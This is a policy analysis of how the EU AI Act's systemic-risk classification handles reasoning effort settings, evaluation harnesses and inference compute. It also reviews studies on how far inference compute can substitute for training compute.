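ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, which lets an evaluator compare models run on the same harness. Even a provider's own features may not bring out everything a model can do. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 originally scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

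## What EU law and official guidance say about settings

ARC Prize can publish two scores for GPT-6 Astra, but the European Commission has to make a single decision on whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The AI Act has no explicit rule on settings. Some of its wording favours particular configurations, mostly by implication, and official guidance adds a little more.

### What counts as "recorded"

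Article 3(64) compares a candidate model's capabilities with those "recorded in" the most advanced models. In ordinary English, a recorded capability is one that someone has observed and written down. The Act doesn't define "recorded", require publication or specify who does the recording. A launch announcement, a result on an independent leaderboard and a confidential report to the regulator could all qualify.

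Nothing in the text requires a "recorded" result to be published, so it is more natural to include any documented result. If only published results counted, any provider could look up the score it had to match, but frontier developers would control the standard, because they choose the settings for their announcements. The Commission would also have to ignore test results that it holds in confidence.

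The definition compares the capabilities a candidate model has with those people have recorded in frontier models. A model that solves a problem only at maximum effort still has that capability. If someone has recorded a frontier model's score at maximum effort, a lower score at its default setting is no reason to lower the standard. On this reading, the evaluator would compare each model's best result, as in the ceiling rule but without a stated ceiling.

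The two verbs are weak evidence for this reading. The Act entered into force shortly before OpenAI released o1, so its drafters were probably not thinking about effort settings. Recital 111 gives the reading some support, since it accepts that people may discover a model's full range of capabilities only after release. But a recital helps interpret an article and doesn't create a rule.

### Models and systems

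The Act's definition concerns models, which Recital 97 distinguishes from systems, so all the effort settings of one set of weights count as one model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. A provider that moved its most compute-intensive reasoning mode into a separate product would therefore have trouble arguing that the mode was a different model.

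It is harder to say what counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the system around it. Developers train a model to respond to effort labels, so the effort setting clearly belongs to the model. A harness that summarises old context looks more like part of the system. A strict evaluator might therefore use Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness instead of its 99.9% with its provider's harness.

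But nobody can test a model without some software around it, and the Standard harness is software too. The Act's distinction doesn't determine how much software the evaluator may add. If a general-purpose harness lets the weights solve more problems, it is reasonable to count those problems as evidence of what the model can do, unless the harness contains the solutions.

If a product's router switches between models, an evaluator would have to test each model separately.

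### Autonomy and tools in Annex XIII

The second route into the class is designation by the Commission, based on criteria listed in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria, including the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The Commission's question-and-answer page also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities.

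The European Commission addresses AI agents in its FAQ on the Act. It says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designation, citing point (e) of the annex, but calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

These criteria are hard to apply to a model without tools. Weights alone can't browse the web or run code, so an evaluator has to test the model in a configuration that includes tools. Autonomy also depends on the configuration. In AISI's tests, frontier models completed much longer cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets, so an evaluator who measured autonomy only at a small budget would badly underestimate it.

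The recital doesn't mention inference compute or define "scalability". The word could cover a model's gains from extra inference compute, but it could equally refer to how easily a provider can run many copies.

The annex guides the Commission's decisions and doesn't bind a provider assessing its model under the first route. Still, designation depends on whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that qualify under that route, so it would be odd to count tools when judging equivalence but ignore them when testing capabilities under the first route.

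### Notifying and contesting

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that no provider has reported, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the Act as currently requiring providers to notify it only when a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold or when they modify an already classified model with enough additional training compute. This interpretation is narrower than Article 52(1), which refers to the whole condition in Article 51(1)(a), however a model meets it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But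 a provider that follows the guidelines would not notify the Commission when a model below the threshold reaches frontier benchmark scores at maximum effort.

The notification requires little information about capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, when a model reaches the threshold, the provider should report its training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the estimate. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, also has practical guidance on notification.

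A provider can contest the classification under Article 52(2) by arguing that "exceptionally" its model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. One way to do this is to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The European Commission says the provider should then submit what it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises adding anything else relevant to capabilities, such as the model's architecture, training techniques, expected tool use and expected context length.

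The Commission's guidelines list tool use and context length, which are parts of a configuration, so the Commission already recognises that it needs to know more about a model than its training compute and weights. The guidelines do not list effort settings, token budgets or numbers of attempts, although these fall under the general advice to include anything relevant. A provider could therefore submit a table of scores at medium effort without omitting any item that the guidelines name.

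Suppose a provider trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model scores 60 at its default setting and 72 at maximum effort, and the best frontier model has a recorded score of 70. If the provider submits only the 60, its model looks clearly weaker than the frontier. But the provider has to produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission could reject a score with no stated setting as too weak to meet that standard.

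For a model below the threshold, uncertainty about settings helps the provider instead. No presumption applies, so the Commission needs its own grounds for designating the model. If the Commission relies on a test run at maximum effort, the provider can object that the setting was unrealistic.

Timing also makes benchmark scores hard to forecast. Providers should estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and may have to notify at that point, when neither the model nor its effort settings exist yet. A forecast has to assume how well the model will use long reasoning, which developers partly determine through reinforcement learning after pre-training.

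The Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". It considers how far training compute exceeds the threshold and the model's achieved or forecast benchmark scores. Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties.

A provider can't escape classification by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, which the provider still has to assess. The guidelines don't discuss providers that switch off a high effort setting. A provider could argue that switching it off makes the model less capable, or the Commission could regard this as a safeguard on a model that remains just as capable. The second view seems stronger, since the weights haven't changed and the provider can switch the setting on again.

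### Adding a stronger reasoning mode after release

A new reasoning mode doesn't create a new model under the guidelines if the provider develops it from the same pre-training run. Whether it affects the model's classification depends on where the model stood before the mode was added.

The guidelines are clearest about a model whose provider has successfully contested its classification. The provider must notify the Commission again if there is "a substantial change in any of the facts" behind the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepted that a model scored well below the frontier, and a new maximum setting then raised its scores to frontier level, the change would very probably qualify. The Commission could then reverse its decision.

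A model below the compute threshold has no earlier decision to reopen. If the new mode gives it high-impact capabilities, Article 51(1)(a) applies from that moment, at least formally. But under the guidelines, the change wouldn't trigger notification unless further training took the model past 10^25 FLOP. Providers should therefore monitor training compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Raising a token cap or selecting a higher default involves no training, however, so the Commission might have to discover the improvement itself.

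A model already in the class stays there when it gains a new mode, and the new mode is handled through risk management. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code of Practice requires a risk-management process before significantly updating an existing model as well as before releasing a new one.

An older model can also fall behind as the frontier advances. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). The provider must wait six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons". The release of a newer frontier model with a much stronger reasoning mode might be such a reason.

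The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model to reason for longer with 10^23 FLOP would use only about 1% of the original compute. Building a better harness would use no training compute, even if it doubled the model's score.

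### Inference compute in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) discusses inference compute more directly than any other official guidance. It covers only models with systemic risk. Providers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55.

In one of the Code's recitals, signatories accept that the chapter concerns models rather than systems, but also that risk assessment should consider the system architecture, other software and "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. According to the Code, these resources matter for the model's effects.

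Signatories also agree to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout the model's lifecycle. They can define these points by time, training compute, user access or inference compute, among other things. For example, a company might repeat its tests whenever it raises the token budget available to customers tenfold. The Code doesn't require signatories to use inference compute as a trigger.

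More thorough evaluations must meet stricter conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators must use methods that are at least state of the art and minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the context in which the provider expects people to use the model. Examples include adapting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding (the harness), tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

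The Future of Life Institute found that in developers' existing reports, cyber evaluations had flexible token limits and some evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks reported pass@5.

Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office describes how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model, and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, their safety margin must allow for capabilities the evaluations may have missed.

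An evaluator who followed these rules would have to justify testing a model only at low effort if attackers could use maximum effort. The Code doesn't authorise applying the same standard to classification. Its safety chapter applies once a model is in the class, so using it to decide which models belong there would be circular. A provider whose model is below the threshold has no duty to run these tests, and one whose model is in the class can comply by other means.

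A risk evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, which doesn't depend on how well other models perform. Classifying a model against the frontier requires a comparison, so the evaluator needs results that are fair to both the candidate and the reference model. It would be unfair to fine-tune a candidate to find its worst possible behaviour and then compare the result with a frontier model's published default score.

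In practice, the Code could make the Commission more likely to miss a model that would match the frontier under the same test conditions. Frontier providers test their models with large inference budgets and report the results to the AI Office, while a smaller provider may have run only standard benchmarks at default settings. If the Commission compared these results directly, the frontier models would have an advantage in inference compute.

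Under the European Commission's Code, a model is exempt from the commitment on security against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The commitment doesn't specify what reasoning effort either model should run at.

### A proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the most detailed method for comparing a model with the frontier. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as members of a pool of 15 outside experts. It doesn't represent the Commission's position, and it doesn't address whether the Act permits using the method to classify models.

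One proposed set has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, GPQA Diamond asks hard science questions, and the top difficulty level of MATH has competition problems. HumanEval asks for short programs. The other two test models as agents, using samples from SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. Under the proposal, a benchmark should be public and, as a guideline, cost no more than $1,000 per model. It must be replaced when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.

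To combine the results, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several measurements that best captures how the models differ. For a model with score x_i on benchmark i, the combined score is

PC1 = Σ v_i × (x_i − m_i) / s_i

Here m_i is the average score on the benchmark, s_i measures how widely scores on it vary, and v_i is the weight from the analysis. In a trial with 33 models and the first four benchmarks, this simplifies to

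PC1 = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

with each score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The combined score captured 69% of the variation between models. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally once the analysis puts them on the same scale, so a simple average would give a similar ranking.

The regulator then chooses a reference model, whose combined score becomes the threshold. For illustration, the study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. These are some of its results:

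| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| o1-mini | 73.9% | 59.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% | 2.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

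The tests run in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro drops out immediately. The others take GPQA and MATH, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45% respectively. Only the models that remain take the other benchmarks and receive a combined score. The percentages are illustrative too.

### No rule for reasoning effort

Under the measurement procedure, the model writes out its reasoning ("chain of thought") and the prompt contains no worked examples. Temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, is set to 1. The MMLU-Pro score comes from one run. Each of the other three scores is the average of three runs, so that a provider can't report its best attempt.

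None of these instructions specifies an effort setting or a token budget. Asking for chain of thought made a large difference to models like GPT-4o, which might otherwise answer immediately. A current reasoning model writes out its reasoning at both low and maximum effort, so a provider could follow the instructions at either setting.

For the agent benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues require tools for running commands, running Python code and editing files. They don't require the best possible software, because they want to measure relative differences between models, not the most each can do. This is reasonable if simple software reduces all models' performance by about the same amount, but models differ in how much they gain from more inference compute.

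DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models because its token budget was too small. The study acknowledges that R1 "constantly runs out of tokens before submitting an answer". Its GPQA score of 7.1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. With 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, R1 would have dropped out at the first stage, while DeepSeek's non-reasoning V3 scored well above the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the trial only as a proof of concept and say that a real assessment would need to be much more rigorous.

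The study also considers providers that deliberately score badly to avoid classification. It would forbid them from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and it proposes statistical checks and whistleblower reports to catch violations. It considers deliberate under-elicitation unlikely on the question-and-answer benchmarks because the procedure specifies the runs in detail. But the procedure doesn't specify the effort setting, so a provider could choose the lowest one and still follow every instruction.

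Another safeguard lets the regulator repeat the test. If the regulator gets a substantially better result "with the same methods the model provider has claimed they were using", its result takes precedence. This catches a provider that lies about its method, but not one that openly reports using low reasoning effort, because repeating the test at low effort would give about the same score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage low scores, since customers may conclude that the model is poor. Effort settings weaken this incentive because a provider can advertise its results at maximum effort and send the regulator those at low effort, and both sets can be accurate.

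### A reference model that doesn't reason

GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, so its threshold reflects what a model could do with short answers. A candidate with a reasoning mode can use far more inference compute and still be measured against that threshold.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, beats GPT-4o by about 1.5 points on the combined score. Mathematics accounts for about 0.93 points of that gap and science for 0.51, while knowledge and programming together add less than 0.1. World-knowledge problems were also among those that gained least from high effort in GIM. Because o1-mini and GPT-4o have different weights, their training must also explain part of the gap.

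Suppose that, without reasoning, a candidate model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA, 46% on MATH and 88% on HumanEval. Its combined score is 0.74, below GPT-4o's. With reasoning on, the same weights score 75%, 58%, 80% and 92%, and the combined score rises to 2.26, far above GPT-4o's.

If the regulator used o1-preview as the reference model instead, the threshold would be 2.79, and this candidate would miss it at both settings. In the trial, nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach GPT-4o's score, but only o3-mini and o1-preview reach o1-preview's. A reference model that doesn't reason therefore tends to put too many models in the class, while one that does can exclude strong models that answer quickly.

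Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice of reference model and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 can answer with or without extended reasoning, so choosing it would still leave the regulator with two possible thresholds.

The study's robustness tests don't resolve this. Random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points left the ranking mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. But random errors raise some scores and lower others, while turning on reasoning mostly raises scores, and only for models that have the option.

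Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, thresholds and run instructions every six months. A revision could add an effort setting and a token budget for both the candidate and the reference model without changing the statistical method. It could also require a check that no run ends before the model has answered.

To make such instructions binding, the Commission would need to use its powers under the Act to adopt delegated acts, which are a type of binding regulation. Article 51(3) lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators, and Article 52(4) lets it update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could use Article 52(4) to add performance at high inference compute as a criterion for designation. The consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold, and Article 51 lists no benchmarks. The Commission could also revise its guidelines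 to ask providers to report effort settings and token budgets when they contest a classification, but the guidelines would remain non-binding.

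## How inference compute can stand in for training compute

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is a useful shortcut only if models trained with less compute usually score lower. Extra inference compute can weaken this relationship, because a model that reasons for longer or makes more attempts sometimes matches one trained with more compute. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to measure how much of one kind of compute can replace the other.

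### Lines of equal score

A benchmark score depends on training compute, C_train, and on the inference compute used per answer, C_inf. Over a moderate range, it often rises by a steady number of points for each tenfold increase in either, so

S ≈ S₀ + a × log₁₀(C_train) + b × log₁₀(C_inf)

Here a is the number of points gained from ten times the training compute, and b is the number gained from ten times the inference compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive the straight-line relation for inference compute in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, using a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a partly random search through learned skills.

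If a tenfold cut in training compute lowers a model's score by *a* points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute raises it by *b* points, then making up for the cut takes 10^(a/b) times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* puts *a* at about 12 points on GPQA Diamond for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The developer would then need 10 times the inference compute if *b* were 12, 100 times if it were 6, and 10,000 times if it were 3. On HealthBench, AISI found a gain of only 0.1 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so inference compute can replace hardly any training compute there.

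On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the combinations that give the same score form a roughly L-shaped line that slopes down from left to right. In the middle, cutting training compute tenfold requires a/b tenfold increases in inference compute to keep the same score. Further left, the line becomes nearly vertical because no amount of reasoning makes up for the missing training. Further right, it flattens because more training no longer reduces the inference compute needed.

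Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, mapped these lines for several techniques and estimated what a developer could expect with models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
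| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the rates in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. Their estimates also predate reasoning models, so they rest on older techniques such as repeated sampling and searching ahead in board games.

One experiment used the board game Hex, varying the size of the game-playing programs and how many future positions each program examined before a move. Even within this one game, the amount of search needed to replace training compute depended on how strong the programs were. For weak programs, a little over 40 times as much search replaced ten times the training compute. For strong programs, about 13 times as much search replaced 40 times the training compute. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

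Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rule: using 10 times the inference compute often helps as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. It cites Villalobos and Atkinson and an earlier study of board games, so it summarizes their evidence rather than making a separate measurement.

### A smaller model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested the trade-off on 500 competition mathematics problems. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. They assumed the same amount of training text for both, so the larger model needed about 14 times the training compute.

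The smaller model used extra inference compute in two ways. It either revised its answer repeatedly or generated many partial solutions, with a second model scoring each step to decide which solutions to pursue. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune models for both revising and scoring, because ordinary models of the time were bad at correcting and checking their own work.

To make the comparison fair, they matched the total compute for training and all later use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

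M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

D_pretrain is the number of pre-training tokens, and D_inference is the number of tokens the model generates over its whole period of use. The first M accounts for the larger model's higher compute use per token. The rest of the expression comes from using, for inference, the training compute that the developer saved by choosing the smaller model. The 3 appears because training takes three times as many operations per weight and token as inference.

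Snell and colleagues considered three levels of use. With M = 14, the formula gives these allowances:

| Tokens generated per pre-training token | Increase in the smaller model's inference compute |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | About 258 times |
| 0.79 | About 63 times |
| 22 | About 16 times |

The questions fell into five difficulty levels, based on how often the smaller model had solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On easy and intermediate questions, the smaller model with extra inference compute generally beat the larger one. On the two hardest levels, the larger model was often better, and its advantage grew with heavier use. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest questions, whichever method was used.

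The test favored the smaller model. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level and didn't count the compute they used to estimate difficulty. The larger model got no extra attempts or revisions. The result is good evidence that a small model can outperform a large one that answers immediately, but not that the small model would do better if both could reason at length.

The allowance is very large for someone with few questions. Suppose a group needs 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10^8 tokens in total, and pre-training used 10^13 tokens. By the same formula, the group could multiply the smaller model's inference compute by nearly 4 million before matching the total cost of the larger one. A company answering billions of questions would have a far smaller allowance.

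### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to express the trade-off is to convert an improvement into the training compute that would have produced it. The compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C_equivalent / C_actual

where C_actual is the training compute of the model without the improvement and C_equivalent is the amount it would have needed to reach the improved score.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates this gain for early reasoning models. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of one developer's models. They used the curve to find the training compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score, then divided it by the training compute of the corresponding model without reasoning. For o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold.

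Across GPQA Diamond, the hardest problems in MATH and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the central estimate was that reasoning raised scores as much as about ten times more training compute would. At that rate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold, can score like a non-reasoning model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the threshold. Training the smaller model to reason would probably add less than 20% to its training compute, for a total below 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

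This equivalence holds only on the benchmarks where Epoch AI measured it, and only against a model that doesn't reason. If the developer also trained the larger model to reason, that model would probably outperform the smaller one again.

The estimate is also very uncertain. For Anthropic's models, the gains ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA. Epoch AI had few models to fit and had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. Other improvements in training methods may also have distorted the fitted curve, which the researchers think could have made their estimates too low.

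### Recent measurements of the exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) measured how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute in newer models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. He grouped published results from Artificial Analysis by estimated training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

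Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300 output tokens over the whole benchmark to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected for ordinary language tasks.

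The increase is probably smaller when measured in floating-point operations, because models with less training compute are often smaller and use less compute per token. Under a common rule for efficient training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters, so using 14 times as many tokens would take only four to five times as many operations. Real models often depart from this rule, so this estimate is rough.

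The groups also contain different models from different developers and years. If the best models in the lower group are newer, better training methods may explain some of their performance, and replacing training compute would take more than 14 times the tokens.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they were released together and have the same effort settings. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every token budget he compared. On the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast with additional tokens as the smaller model's, so longer reasoning would widen the gap. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more from additional tokens. He suggests that the smaller model can catch up more on easier tasks.

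In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) measured inference compute by estimating operations instead of counting tokens. They ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models above 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute per question. Here too, the models differed in how their developers had trained them, so the results can't be attributed to inference compute alone.

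Developers can improve the exchange rate by planning for it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, trained and tested small models on eight simple tasks and described the results with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

L is a measure of error based on pass@k, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts per question. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Training compute is 6ND, and inference compute is proportional to 2Nk, so a model half the size can be trained on twice as many tokens and make twice as many attempts with the same compute.

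When Roberts and colleagues fixed both training and inference compute, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual rule recommends. They then trained such models and confirmed that they did better. Two models with the same training compute can therefore gain very different amounts from repeated attempts. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so their predictions for training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP are a long extrapolation.

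A developer can also use more inference compute without generating more tokens, by running each token through some of the model's layers a second time. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested this on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. After further training on about 5 billion tokens, the looped model was as good as the same model without looping trained on 1.18 times as many tokens. But looping raised training compute by 16% to 25%, depending on how one counts, so it saved almost no training compute and increased the compute needed for every later answer.

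### Three causes that the famous cases mix

DeepSeek-R1 appears to be a clear case of inference compute replacing training compute. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the Act's threshold, and notes that R1 still matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. The poster doesn't show how the training compute figure was derived or give one for o1, so we can't tell from it how much training compute R1 saved.

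R1 needed long reasoning, since it did very badly with too few tokens in the trial for the Joint Research Centre. But its developers had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, along with other training methods.

GPT-5 is a similar case. In a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Yafah Edelman and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the phases after pre-training, with a smaller model. They expected the decline to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more. The reduction came at least partly from a different way of training, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain GPT-5's performance.

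Cases like these combine three causes. Training a model to reason changes its weights. Letting it reason for longer uses more inference compute but doesn't change the weights. Training it on a stronger model's outputs also changes the weights, but the resulting model may need no extra reasoning in use.

Reasoning training happens before release, so it is part of training compute. It can grow quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1. If this phase was originally 2% of total training compute, a tenfold increase would raise the total by 18%. If it was 20%, the total would nearly triple. The early gains from reasoning training took little compute, but as developers expand it, it may add noticeably to total training compute.

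A developer can also have a strong reasoning model solve many problems, keep the solutions with correct answers and train another model on them. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI suspects this happened with Grok-3, whose non-reasoning version did well on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. A model trained this way benefits from its teacher's abilities without repeating all of the teacher's training. Caparelli Piochi treats this as a separate way for models below the threshold to become capable.

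The same method can turn inference compute into better weights. A developer lets a model reason at great length, then trains the next model to reach the same answers with fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla considers this loop a more serious problem for compute thresholds than longer reasoning by finished models. He estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis' index at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year, which would also make such training data much cheaper to produce. He calls the evidence circumstantial, because outsiders can't see whether developers run the loop.

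The effect of reasoning on a model's performance is hard to separate from other causes afterwards. For example, comparing DeepSeek's R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from, does not isolate that effect. Epoch AI points out that V3 had already learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

General progress in training methods adds to the confusion. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. R1 came out about four months after o1, so at that rate, general progress alone would have cut the training compute needed to a quarter. But this saving isn't independent of the three causes, because the models behind the estimate may also have learned to reason or trained on other models' outputs.

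Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a better separation of the effects of reasoning training and longer reasoning, because the same weights can run with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic had made it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning training. On that assumption, about half of the compute-equivalent gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning. The two factors multiply, so if they contributed equally to a tenfold gain, each would be about 3.2. In the earlier example, the model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would score like one trained with just under 10^25 FLOP with extended reasoning off, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP with it on.

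Even this split probably overstates the contribution of training. With extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it used more inference compute in both modes. Turning extended reasoning on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

### Where the substitution stops

In the formula that Roberts and colleagues used, more attempts shrink only the last term, G / k^γ. Even with unlimited attempts, the error can't fall below E + A / N^α + B / D^β, which depends on the model's size and training data, so a line of equal score eventually turns vertical. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade-off often works over a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every release period he examined, although newer models kept improving up to larger token budgets.

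The price of replacing training can also rise steeply with the difficulty of the task. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek reasoning models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They used problems whose size they could control, such as adding a list of n numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly as

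p ≈ exp(−n / ν)

if we leave out the small adjustments in their full formula. The value of ν, which indicates how long a list the model can handle, was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

For a list of 200 numbers, this gives the largest model a 58% chance of success and the smallest about 0.05%. The smallest would need about 1,700 independent attempts to have the same chance of getting at least one correct sum. Larger models didn't use noticeably fewer tokens, so each attempt by the smallest takes about 47 times less compute, and 1,700 attempts take about 36 times as much as one attempt by the largest. For a list of 400 numbers, the smallest model would need about 1.5 million attempts to match the largest, and 33,000 times the compute. Doubling the length of the list therefore makes this compute ratio about 900 times larger.

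A model may use most of its compute budget on a problem it can't solve. Prucs and colleagues found that 97% of the models they tested used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

Missing knowledge also limits how far inference compute can stand in for training compute. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, although Epoch AI thinks weak image understanding may be part of the reason. A model with a web browser could look up a missing fact using a few thousand tokens, but then the browser would be making up for the missing training, which longer reasoning alone would not do.

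The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on having a way to choose between them. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers are easy to check, a million times the inference compute could replace up to 1,000 times the training compute. When answers are hard to check, the limit was about 28 times the inference compute, which replaced ten times the training compute. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Extra compute was better used on more attempts than on more training data when the task was easy enough and a good scoring model could pick the best answer.

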